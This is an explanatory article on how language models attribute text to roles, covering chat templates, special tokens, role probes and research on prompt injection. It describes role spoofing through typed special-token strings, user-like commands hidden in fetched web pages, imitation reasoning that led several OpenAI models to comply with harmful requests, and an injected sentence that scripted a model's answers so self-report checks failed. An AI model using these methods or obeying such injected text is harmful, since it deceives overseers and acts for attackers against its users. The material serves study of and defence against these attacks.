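# How language models tell who wrote what: formatting markers and surface style

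## How a conversation is written for a model, and what tracking its sources would take

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts which token comes next. A chatbot runs such a model in a loop. Software adds the user's message to the sequence, the model extends the sequence one token at a time, and the software displays the new tokens as a reply. An agent is a chatbot with tools. The model can generate a request to search the web, open a file or run code, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the same sequence.

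The sequence therefore mixes text from senders the model should treat very differently. It may contain instructions from the company that built the application, a request from the person using it, an unvetted web page, and the model's own earlier words. Conversation formats sort this text into roles, usually system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool. Source attribution is the role a model treats a span of text as coming from, which may differ from the role the format gave it.

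Roles began as labels that people typed into their prompts. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, recall that in 2020 GPT-3 might continue a bare question with another question, so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to make an answer more likely. With ChatGPT in 2022, the software began adding the labels, and users could no longer change them. Engineers later added roles for tools and for reasoning as they ran into problems that needed them.

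### The same exchange as records and as tokens

Suppose a developer builds a city guide and instructs the model to answer questions about local attractions briefly. A user asks whether the museum opens on Mondays. The model calls a tool that fetches the museum's web page, which contains the opening hours and, below them, a visitor's comment: "Could you also list the cafés nearby?" The model replies that the museum is closed on Mondays.

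The program stores this as five records. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes the usual format as a list in which each entry has a role field and a content field. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, says that the application always sets the role, while the model writes only the content of its own messages. This form keeps the visitor's comment distinct from a request by the user, because the comment is in the content of a record whose role is "tool", and one line of code could check that role.

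A chat template, a fixed set of rules that comes with each model, converts the list of records into the single token sequence that the model receives. It places role markers (Ye and colleagues call them role tags) around each message to show where it begins and who sent it.

OpenAI (2025) documents one such template in detail in its guide to the Harmony response format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Every message opens with a start token, number 200006 in the vocabulary, followed by a header that begins with the role name in ordinary text. Token 200008 closes the header, the content follows, and token 200007 usually ends the message.

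In this template, the developer's instruction from the museum exchange appears near the beginning, under the role name "developer" (Harmony keeps its system message for things like the model's identity, the date and the built-in tools). The user's question follows under "user". The tool call is an assistant message whose header also names the tool. It ends with a different special token, at which the software stops the model and runs the tool. The software then adds the web page, including the hours and the comment, as a single message whose header starts with the tool's own name and doesn't contain the word "tool". Finally, the template adds a start token and the word "assistant", and the model writes its reply from there. If the model reasons before calling the tool, that reasoning is also an assistant message, and only the channel name "analysis" in its header distinguishes it from text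 meant for the user.

Hugging Face warns that without the unfinished message at the end, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates vary even between models trained from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts markers around each user message and leaves the assistant's text without a speaker label, while Zephyr-7B's labels the speaker of every message. Either model would perform much worse with the wrong markers.

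Anyone can type the word "user", so the security of the arrangement depends on the start token, a special token with a single reserved vocabulary entry that ordinary text should never produce. The token is written as a short string of letters and punctuation, and a web page can contain that string. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, should then cut the string into several ordinary tokens, as it would any other text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the open model family Qwen3, the start token's twelve-character string can reach the model either as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to identical text, so a person reading the logs would see no difference.

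The server's tokenizer determines whether the model receives the string split into ordinary tokens or as the reserved token, and some common set-ups don't split it. When the string appears in a tool result, for example, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, passes it to the model as the reserved token. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers splits it.

### A rule that would settle every sender

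If the tokenizer works correctly, tracking senders is easy. The role of any piece of text is given by the role name right after the most recent genuine special token. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule and shows that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, needs only two layers to apply it.

Harmony needs a slightly more complicated version, though none of the additions is hard. Its headers contain other special tokens, so the model has to search for a start token specifically. The model must also know that a tool's name means the tool role, and it must read the channel to tell reasoning from a reply.

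Under this rule, the visitor's comment is tool output, because the nearest start token before it opens the web page's message and is followed by the name of the page-fetching tool. Rewording the comment doesn't change this, and neither does typing an imitation of a user marker in front of it, because the model receives the imitation as ordinary tokens.

The rule recovers the assigned role, which can differ from the real author. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the user role as covering end users' input but also as a catch-all for data, and notes that developers may send "assistant" messages the model never generated. Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models has no separate tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer's program returns a tool's output in a "user" message, inside a block labelled as a tool result. When a user pastes a letter from their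 landlord into a message, the landlord's words also get the user role.

A model can't rely on role markers alone to tell who wrote what. Under the Model Spec, quoted text has no authority even inside a user's message, and the role marker doesn't show where a quotation starts, so the model has to read the content to find it. The model makes an error when it lets wording override the marker and treats text as coming from a role other than its true one, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

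### Why training doesn't force the rule on a model

Developers train a model on example conversations rather than programming the rule in. They adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the assistant's next token. Standard training, as Ye and colleagues note, doesn't score the model's predictions inside user and tool messages. It also doesn't require the model to identify who sent each message. Knowing the sender helps only because a good reply to a user differs from a good reply to a web page, and any method of telling them apart will work.

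In ordinary conversations, marker, style (wording, syntax, register and layout) and position all indicate the same role. User messages carry user markers and tend to be short and full of requests. Tool results carry tool markers and look like web pages or structured data. System instructions come at the start. Edelman and colleagues argue that, because these cues agree, both correct and incorrect rules can identify the role almost perfectly on the training data. The difference between the rules shows only when the cues conflict.

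The correct rule accepts only the real start token, while a sloppier rule also accepts typed imitations of it. If no training conversation contains an imitation, the two rules give the same answer on every example, so training favors neither. A model that went by style alone would sometimes mistake who wrote a message, such as when a user pastes in a log file or just types "yes", so training on ordinary data should push it somewhat towards using the markers. How strongly depends on how often such messages appear and how much they change what a good reply looks like.

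The visitor's comment is useful because it has a tool marker but sounds like a user, so the candidate rules make different predictions about it.

| What the model goes by | Role it gives the comment | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine role markers | Tool | Only a real special token |
| Anything that looks like a marker | Tool | A typed imitation of a user marker |
| Style | User | Rewriting the comment so that it no longer sounds like a request |
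| Position | Whatever role usually stands at that point, however the comment is worded | Moving it |
| Written labels | Not user, since the page has no such label | A plain sentence saying that the user wrote it |
| A mixture | Depends on the weight of each cue | Any of the above, by degrees |

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, defend a view close to the third row. They hold that models usually go by style when it conflicts with the marker, although position and written labels also matter. Edelman and colleagues favour the last row, a mixture of cues that varies from model to model. The mixture view is the most likely to be right but the least informative, since some set of weights will fit almost any single result. It is useful only if experiments vary one cue at a time and the weights estimated from one test predict the results of the next.

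### Attribution, obedience and recognition

Misjudging who asked about cafés does little harm, but the same kind of mistake is a concern in prompt injection, where a model follows instructions placed in a low-authority channel, such as a web page or an email. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, give the example of an email assistant that opens a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and does so.

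Researchers at OpenAI argued that models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from strangers. They trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user requests, and user requests outrank tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, if the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish. To teach this, the researchers broke compound requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted with higher-ranked ones, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the conflicting instructions. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attempts to extract its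 system message 63% better. Its resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

That was the first training method of its kind, and later rankings have more levels. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 has five levels of authority and gives tool output none. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains models on five levels, and builds the severity of a violation into the training objective.

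To apply any such ranking, a model must first assign a role to each text. If it assigns the wrong role, it can follow the ranking faultlessly and still give the text the wrong priority. Role spoofing, a prompt injection that imitates a more trusted role, exploits this. Which role a model assigns to a text is therefore a separate question from whether it then obeys the ranking. A model may also do neither and simply recognise a known attack.

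It is rarely possible to tell from the reply alone which of these happened. If the museum agent lists some cafés, it may have attributed the comment to the user, or it may have correctly attributed it to the web page and answered anyway. Ye and colleagues raise this problem about earlier studies that moved instructions from one role to another and found the output often unchanged. The same problem arises if the page contained an order to upload a password file and the agent ignored it. The agent may have placed the order in the tool role and given it no authority, refused because the order resembled many requests for password files in its training, or attributed the order to the user and refused because it was dangerous.

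Edelman and colleagues account for the last case by also sending the model the same request in a real user message. In one set of tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, Claude Opus 5 carried out the malicious task only 28.6% of the time when the user asked for it. A low success rate for an injected version of those tasks would be weak evidence about attribution unless it was compared with that baseline.

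It is harder to tell whether a model is recognising known attacks or working out who wrote the text. Ye and colleagues point to models that score almost perfectly on fixed sets of known injections but fail at rates approaching 100% against human testers, who rephrase until something works. They take this as a sign that current defences rely on memorised attacks. The gap shows that resistance depends on phrasing, which it wouldn't if a model strictly followed the markers and the ranking. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the model misjudges the sender under some phrasings or identifies the sender correctly but follows the injection anyway.

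Scores for obedience have the same limit. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that overall compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that respect for the order of authority improved. Those figures measure the models' behavior, which might have improved partly because the models got better at telling who wrote what, or only because they got better at obeying.

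### Activations, probes and ablations

Researchers can examine a model's activations to study which role it assigned to a text, regardless of what it then did. An activation is a vector, a long list of numbers, that the network computes for each token at each layer. Later layers work from these vectors, so if the network represents a text's sender at all, the information has to be somewhere in them.

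A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read such a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into probabilities, for instance that a token belongs to the user or to a tool. In ordinary conversations, style and markers go together, so a model can learn the wrong rule. A probe trained on those conversations could likewise score well by detecting style alone. Ye and colleagues avoid this by training theirs on the same neutral text placed inside each role's markers in turn. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

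Ablations give stronger evidence of cause. An ablation removes one feature of the input and leaves the rest unchanged, so any change in the model's behaviour or the probe's reading comes from that removal. Researchers can delete the role markers from a conversation and keep every word, or they can keep the markers and rewrite the words. Ye and colleagues rewrote the words by having a second model rephrase a passage to remove its telltale style while keeping its argument. Rewriting isolates the cause less well than deleting markers, because a paraphrase may change more than style.

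## How researchers measure which source a model assigns to a text

Formatting markers and style nearly always go together in real chats, so a probe trained on those chats can score well by detecting markers, style or a blend of the two, and its accuracy doesn't show which it detects.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) uses algebra to show that a probe can separate two classes perfectly while also responding to something else. The same argument applies to roles. Let T be 1 for a token with a user marker and 0 for any other, and let N be 1 if the text sounds like a user and 0 if it doesn't. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives every user-marked token at least 1 and every other token at most 0.5, so it separates the two groups as perfectly as the first. But if someone rewrites the text so that it no longer sounds like a user, and keeps the marker,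 only the second probe's output changes.

Klein also measured how large the effect can get by training a set of probes to detect praise for a restaurant's service, using reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes that tied for the best accuracy on the model Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad service and good. Most of the effect went away when Klein balanced the training data so that the two opinions were unrelated. In chats, marker and style agree even more often than the opinions in these reviews, so a probe needs training data in which they are less closely linked.

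### The same web passage in every role

To build role probes for each model, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of non-conversational web text. They put a copy of each passage inside the markers of each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, has the same wording in all five copies, so the wording can't help a classifier tell them apart.

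The researchers ran the model over every copy of the passage and kept the activations of the passage's own tokens. They discarded the activations of the role markers, which they define as everything the chat template requires to open or close a role, including line breaks and the role's name. They wanted to measure how a marker affects the text after it, and if they had kept the marker activations, the probe could have scored well by recognising the marker tokens.

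Many templates for reasoning models put the reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the visible reply starts after a closed block of reasoning. If that block were always empty, a probe could learn to measure the distance from the reasoning marker. Ye and colleagues therefore filled it with random text of varying length and discarded the filler's activations. The filler pushed the assistant copy further along the sequence, so they put matching filler at the start of the other copies to keep a token's position from indicating its role.

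At each layer they then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for more than two classes. It learns a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role $r$. Given a token's activation $h$, the probability of role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the roles on the list. This probability is the token's role score. Ye and colleagues call it Userness for the user role, Toolness for the tool role and CoTness for reasoning (after "chain of thought"). The score for a whole passage is the average over its tokens, and they usually report a layer near the middle of the network.

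The researchers accept a probe only if it accurately identifies the role on neutral passages it hasn't seen and also works on real, correctly marked conversations, which it was never trained on. In a chat about growing tomatoes with the open model gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness (the probability the probe assigns to text being reasoning), compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies.

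The second check rules out a probe that works only because of a quirk in the artificial data. It can't show whether the markers or the style produce the score on a real chat, because both again indicate the same source. Ye and colleagues tested that separately by removing the markers from the tomato chat. The scores hardly changed, which is their first evidence that style produces them.

### Random tokens in whole conversations

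Edelman and colleagues took the idea further by removing language altogether. They generated artificial conversations whose messages were filled with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The turns followed a realistic order, with a tool result after every tool call, and message lengths varied widely around a median of forty tokens.

| | Ye and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
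| Text inside the markers | Web passages, identical in every role | Random tokens |
| Setting | A single message | A whole conversation |
| Roles told apart | System, user, reasoning, assistant, tool | Tool, or anything from the user or assistant |
| Activations | One probe for each layer | One probe for all layers together |
| Separate documents | 250 | 86,650 |

A probe trained on single messages can learn what trace a marker leaves on the text that follows it. But single messages never show a user's message followed by a tool result, so if the activations in the tool result still carry a trace of the earlier user marker, the probe won't have learned to discount it. Whole conversations supply thousands of such cases, because a token can follow many markers while its label depends only on the nearest one.

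Web prose is also not entirely neutral, because many tools return web pages. Keeping the passage constant stops the probe from using this association, but its weights still fit the activations of one kind of text. Random tokens avoid that problem, but they are unlike anything the model normally reads. Edelman and colleagues also use coarser labels. Their probe can show that a model doesn't assign a passage to the tool role, but not whether it assigns the passage to the user or to its own earlier output.

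Edelman and colleagues compared the two probe designs as detectors of injected text. They rebuilt the earlier design in more than a hundred configurations for each of two models and kept the best, but their own probes still did better. They attribute this to their use of whole conversations. That may be right, but the training data also differed in variety. Both kinds of probe learned from roughly a million labelled tokens, but one kind's tokens came from about 350 times as many documents as the other's, which could by itself explain part of the gap.

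### Asking the model who sent a passage

A simpler method is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues give it a conversation, then add a user message that quotes a few words occurring exactly once in the conversation and asks whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. This method doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on commercial models.

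In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask each model whether it wrote a message. They ask with the possible answers in both orders, in case a model favours whichever comes first. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message carried the assistant's marker and at most 0.07 when the same text carried a different marker.

Edelman and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the wording of the question. In their data, models that are fooled by misleading style seem to resist imitation markers, and vice versa, but the researchers think this pattern is weaker than it first appears.

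A more serious problem is that the model reads the question in the same token sequence as the text being asked about. Edelman and colleagues first tried self-report on 1,000 clean conversations and 1,000 with an injection. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, attributed every clean tool result correctly and misattributed part of every injected one, so self-report separated the two sets perfectly. The researchers then added a sentence to the injected text telling the model how to answer any later question about where a message came from. Detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, while the team's role probes still flagged every case.

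A model that gives the scripted answer has followed an instruction in a tool result, which is the failure the question was meant to detect. The probe readings stayed steady, which suggests that the added sentence changed the model's answer but barely changed its internal attribution.

Self-report can also fail without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that in 13 of 25 open models, activations distinguished the model's own messages from the same text in other roles. Only seven of those 13 models recognised their own messages when asked, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has no record of the source.

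### Inferring the source from what the model does

To separate which source a model assigns to a request from its willingness to carry the request out, Edelman and colleagues divide the model's success rate on injected requests by its success rate when a genuine user makes the same requests. On part of AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's tasks 47.8% of the time when the request came in a tool result and 49.8% of the time when the user made it, a ratio of 96%.

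They also built a test environment in which the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks come from the same pool. Each task in a setting ends in a different tool call, so the researchers can tell from the call whether an agent followed the injection or did the user's task, and they never have to interpret an agent doing nothing.

Even a ratio near 100% doesn't show which source the model assigned to the text, because a model that correctly placed the text in the tool role but followed instructions from tools as readily as those from users would produce the same ratio.

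Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a game in which the right move depends on who wrote a message, not on obedience. The system message sets up a number-guessing game, and in a later message the writer says they have chosen the number. If that message carries the assistant's marker, the model should invite the other player to guess. If it carries the user's marker, the model should guess. The researchers never ask the model who wrote the message. A model can also fail by misunderstanding the rules, so they count a version of the game for a given model only if the model plays differently in the two cases and answers a control question.

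### How much a role score shows

Ye and colleagues often describe a role score as what the model "thinks" or "believes" about a token. One reason to be cautious about this wording is that the probabilities must add up to one, so a probe has to divide them among the roles on its list and cannot register "none of these". Suppose the visitor's comment scores 60% user, 30% tool and 10% assistant. Removing the assistant role from the formula changes the scores to 67% user and 33% tool, although nothing in the model has changed.

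Ye and colleagues expected unmarked text to score about 33% on each of three roles, as if the probe were guessing. This isn't guaranteed, because a linear classifier can give any role 95% on input unlike its training data. One high score on unusual text therefore means little. But they found that the scores sorted unmarked text by the role it originally came from, which is harder to dismiss.

Comparing scores across texts is more informative than reading each score on its own. *CounterSteer* (2026), a study of suppressing prompt injection by altering activations, subtracts the probe's raw score for the tool role from its raw score for the user role, which keeps the other roles from affecting the result. On gpt-oss-20b, the injected text scored closer to tool than to user in 96% of samples, which, taken literally, means the model identified the source correctly nearly every time. Yet successful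 attacks had higher user scores than failed ones at all 12 layers examined.

Ye and colleagues argue that marker and style are the same thing inside the model, because probes trained only on markers also respond to style. They add in a footnote that the two are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". This qualification is important because a probe measures only how far an activation lies along one direction and ignores everything at right angles to it.

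Suppose a user marker shifts the activation by 1 along a first axis, and a user's style shifts it by 2 along the same axis and by 10 along a second. A probe that reads only the first axis would detect the same signal for both, but twice as strong for style. A later layer that also reads the second axis could easily tell them apart. The model would have two overlapping features and might still use the marker for some purposes.

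Klein's restaurant reviews contain a real case of such overlap. Even after balanced training, opinions about food shifted some of the service probes on Qwen2.5-7B by up to 28% of the distance between bad service and good. The model represents food and service along similar directions, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). This overlap doesn't mean that the model can't tell food from service.

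The direction that a probe finds also depends on the method. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the system and the user, then probed its activations to predict which it would follow. Three standard methods reached peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%, but they found very different directions, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30. A classifier given only basic facts about each test, such as the type of conflict and the phrasing style, already reached 80%, so the best probe beat that baseline by 17 points, far less than it beat chance.

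A weak probe is also inconclusive, because the method only works when a linear classifier can separate the roles. Ye and colleagues report that the user and assistant roles separated well in every model they tried, but reasoning did so less often. They say the roles separate unusually well in gpt-oss-20b, the source of many of their most detailed results.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

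Some of what a probe reads may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, points out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features read by a probe for true statements overlap with those that affect the model's answers. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of separate features. Only about 12% of the features that best matched the probe were also among those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%.

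One way to look for evidence that a model uses role information is to check whether role scores correlate with its behaviour. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two other open models and measured how strongly the probes scored injected text as system text. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. On a Qwen model, AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for unsuccessful ones. On a Gemma model, it was 0.80 and 0.76.

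That supports a link between role scores and success, though Gupta and Tembey caution that the scores may reflect differences in wording, length or type of attack. Their data contain one such difference, because they replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that had an added line presenting the instruction as authoritative. That line might well raise the system score by itself. These replacements make up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen, where the score gap between successful and failed attacks is wider, so the added line can't explain much of the gap on Qwen.

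A better test is to change the model's activation along the direction a probe found and see whether its behaviour follows. Results so far are mixed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes on four kinds of conflict raised compliance with the system's instruction only from 13% to 16%. Steering with the average of four other probes' directions, one per kind of conflict, raised it to 53%. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) finds that a probe can read the role signal in Qwen-2.5-7B at earlier layers than those where changing that signal has a large effect on which tool the model chooses.

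Li and colleagues report the clearest positive result. At each layer, they took the activations for a model's own message and replaced eight components with those from the same text presented as a user message. All six models they tested (one of them both with and without reasoning) then almost never claimed the message as theirs. The edits also changed which part the models played in the guessing game, whereas edits along random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore use the same signal when they state who wrote a message and when they choose a part without stating it, at least for telling their own words from a user's.

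*CounterSteer* tested whether prompt injection depends on how a model tells a user from a tool. Shifting activations along the user-role direction changed the success rate of attacks on gpt-oss-20b. A shift of matched size had no effect on Qwen3-30B, although shifting along a direction derived from the model's behaviour did. The study concludes that the role reading is "a model-specific correlate" of following injections. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the marker in four models, including a Qwen3-30B model, so for that model the probe may be measuring something that has little to do with why injections succeed.

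## Writing style as a cue to the source

The best evidence that style governs attribution begins with a test by Ye and colleagues. They took the tomato chat they had used to check their role probes, ran it through gpt-oss-20b three times with the same words but different role markers, and compared the role scores.

The researchers made three versions of a conversation in which a beginner asks a model how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. The model reasons before each reply. The first version has the correct formatting markers, and the second has none. The third puts the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and replies, in a single user message.

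| Markers | Reasoning text: score as reasoning | User text: score as user | Reply text: score as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

In the third version, the markers label every word as the user's, but the reasoning text had a user score of 2% and the replies had a score of 1%. If the markers alone determined the score, the reasoning text would have scored near 100%.

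In the second version, the probe sorted text without markers almost as well as before, even though it was trained only on the effect of markers. Something in the words must therefore push the activations in the same direction as a real marker does, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it is the style.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what this experiment shows. The researchers kept the turns in their original order, and a question followed by notes about it and then an answer is easy to recognise however each part is written. Their appendix also defines style for these tests as the "semantic and syntactic content" of a text, which includes its meaning. The tomato conversation shows that the text as a whole outweighs the marker. To show that the manner of writing is responsible, they needed to change only that.

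### The same test on four models

The researchers first checked that the result wasn't peculiar to one chat or model. They took 200 conversations from two public collections of real chats, kept only the human messages, and had each of four open models write its own replies. They then wrapped each whole conversation in tool markers, which imitates an agent opening a web page and finding text that sounds like a user.

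| Model | User text in user markers: user / tool score | User text in tool markers: user / tool score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% / 0.0% | 87.6% / 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% / 3.8% | 85.2% / 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% / 5.3% | 78.7% / 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% / 4.1% | 75.7% / 19.5% |

With the wrong markers, user-like text still scored 76% to 88% as user, and its tool score stayed below 20%. Style already outweighed the markers in early layers, and this did not reverse in later ones.

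The markers do have an effect, though, and percentages make it look smaller than it is. A better scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two roles' probabilities. From the formula for a role probe,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{user}\mid h)}{P(\text{tool}\mid h)} = (w_{\text{user}}-w_{\text{tool}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{user}}-b_{\text{tool}})$$

so the log-odds depend only on how far the activation $h$ lies along one direction. If the text and the marker each push the activation some distance along that direction, their effects simply add up on this scale.

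For Qwen3-30B-A3B with user markers, the log-odds are $\ln(83.6/4.1) \approx 3.0$, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of "user". With tool markers, they are $\ln(75.7/19.5) \approx 1.4$, or about 4 to 1. Changing the marker cut the odds by a factor of five, but they still clearly favoured "user".

If the text contributes $s$, a user marker adds $m$ and a tool marker subtracts $m$, then $s + m = 3.0$ and $s - m = 1.4$, so $s = 2.2$ and $m = 0.8$. Under this assumption, the text counts for nearly three times as much as the marker. The same calculation gives $m$ of about 0.5 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.7 for Nemotron. For gpt-oss-20b, the tool score under user markers rounds to zero, so the calculation gives only lower bounds of 2.7 for $m$ and 4.9 for $s$, but the text still counts for more than the marker.

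This is a rough additive reading. The published scores are averages over many tokens, so a tool score of 19.5% could mean that every token shifted a little or that a fifth of them switched completely. The split also assumes that the two markers shift the log-odds equally in opposite directions, and $s$ covers everything apart from the markers, including the text's position and any bias in the probe. If the reading is right, the log-odds without markers should fall between the other two values, and Ye and colleagues report that unmarked text often did score between them.

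The log-odds also show a larger effect on the models' own replies than the percentages do. Ye and colleagues describe the markers as "nearly invisible" in replies, since reply text in tool markers still scored 85% to 98% as assistant. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the assistant score fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. But the tool score rose from 0.5% to 7.2%, so the odds of "assistant" over "tool" fell from about 185 to 1 to about 13 to 1. That is a bigger effect than the marker had on user text, but it barely changed the assistant score because that score started so close to 100%.

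Agents also rarely read an entire chat inside one tool message. In a more realistic test, Ye and colleagues hid user-like commands in web pages that an agent fetched. Across 100 such pages, the commands scored an average of 51% as user and 33% as tool, a much narrower lead. The real web page around a command may give more cues that it came from a tool. That would also fit the *CounterSteer* result, in which injected text nearly always scored closer to tool than to user, though that study used different texts and probes.

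### Rewriting imitation reasoning in plain prose

To isolate writing style, the researchers needed a role with a recognisable style. Users don't share one, but the reasoning of OpenAI's late-2025 reasoning models was terse and fragmentary, with favourite words and frequent references to safety rules.

Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. In the user's message, after each request, they placed imitation reasoning, written by another model, which concluded that the request was allowed. Without the imitation, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the six models complied with 61% on average: three versions of GPT-5 complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three models with more than 80%.

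Then the second model rewrote each imitation in ordinary prose, keeping its argument. Success fell on every model, to an average of 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the original imitations had an average role score of 79% as reasoning, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. After rewriting, they averaged 29% as reasoning and 63% as user.

The researchers also changed one feature of the style at a time:

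| Change to the imitation | Score as reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Syntax | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Turning the clipped fragments into full sentences lowered attack success the most, by 35 points. Replacing typical phrases lowered it by 19 points, and replacing "we" and "us" lowered it by only 3. These drops add up to 57 points, close to the 51-point drop from the full rewrite, so the features seem to work largely independently of one another.

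It isn't clear which models this breakdown covers. The paper labels it gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% and 10% match the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b alone scored above 80% in the main test. The 20% score for fully rewritten text also differs from the 29% reported elsewhere. The order of the features is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

The single phrase has a striking effect, but style may not be the only reason. The phrase refers to the user in the third person, which people rarely do when writing about themselves, so it is evidence about who is speaking. A careful human reader who couldn't see the markers would use it too.

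A smaller cue, the space before a word, is harder to justify. Many tokenizers have separate entries for a word with and without that space. In gpt-oss-20b's chat template, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so its first word has no leading space. Ye and colleagues found that the spaceless version of one common opening word strongly raised the reasoning score, while the ordinary version didn't. A person would see no difference in style between the two. The model has apparently learned a side effect of the template, which ordinary text can reproduce without any special token.

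Imitation reasoning started with a low reasoning score, which climbed as the text went on. Each phrase typical of reasoning may add a little evidence, or the real user marker may lose influence with distance. Distance can't fully explain the rise, because the rewritten versions were just as far from the marker and their scores never climbed as high.

### Absurd justifications

If a model mistakes imitation reasoning for its own, it should act on the conclusion without checking the argument again. Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the plausible justifications with plainly irrelevant ones, such as a remark about what the user was wearing. The irrelevant ones worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones.

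Plausible arguments from a user in plain prose succeeded only 10% of the time, so the models don't accept just any excuse. But when the arguments were written in the style of the models' reasoning, their quality made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the models mistook the text for conclusions they had already reached.

The result also fits a simpler explanation. A passage of terse notes that ends in a decision to help may make a helpful answer the most likely continuation, whoever the model takes the author to be. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. The high reasoning scores support the first explanation, provided that they measure something the model uses.

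### What else the rewriting changed

The second model was instructed to keep the content when rewriting but to remove unusual terminology and repetition. Official-sounding terms and repeated claims that a rule permits something might make a model more likely to comply, even if it correctly identifies the user as the writer.

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and only 16 harmful requests. The imitations again succeeded more often, on 12 of the 16 requests (75%), compared with 4 (25%) for the rewritten versions.

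Mogford then compared the activations of the two versions and found that about 95% of the difference lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. Rewriting clearly changes much besides the role score, which leaves plenty of room for another cause, but this result doesn't show that there is one. Any change of wording alters activations in many ways, and the probe reads only a few directions out of thousands, so the remaining 5% isn't obviously small.

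Charles Ye, who comments on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, largely accepted the objection. He replied that rewriting "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", which makes other causes hard to rule out. He considers a different experiment cleaner. In that experiment, the team kept an injected command fixed and varied only the written label around it.

The changes to single features are also a partial answer. Replacing one two-word phrase removed almost a third of the successes, even though it left the argument, the terminology and most of the repetition intact. Such a small edit seems unlikely to have made the argument so much less persuasive. The larger drop from changing the syntax is more open to doubt, because turning fragments into sentences changes nearly every line.

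### Whether the result depends on the text or the model

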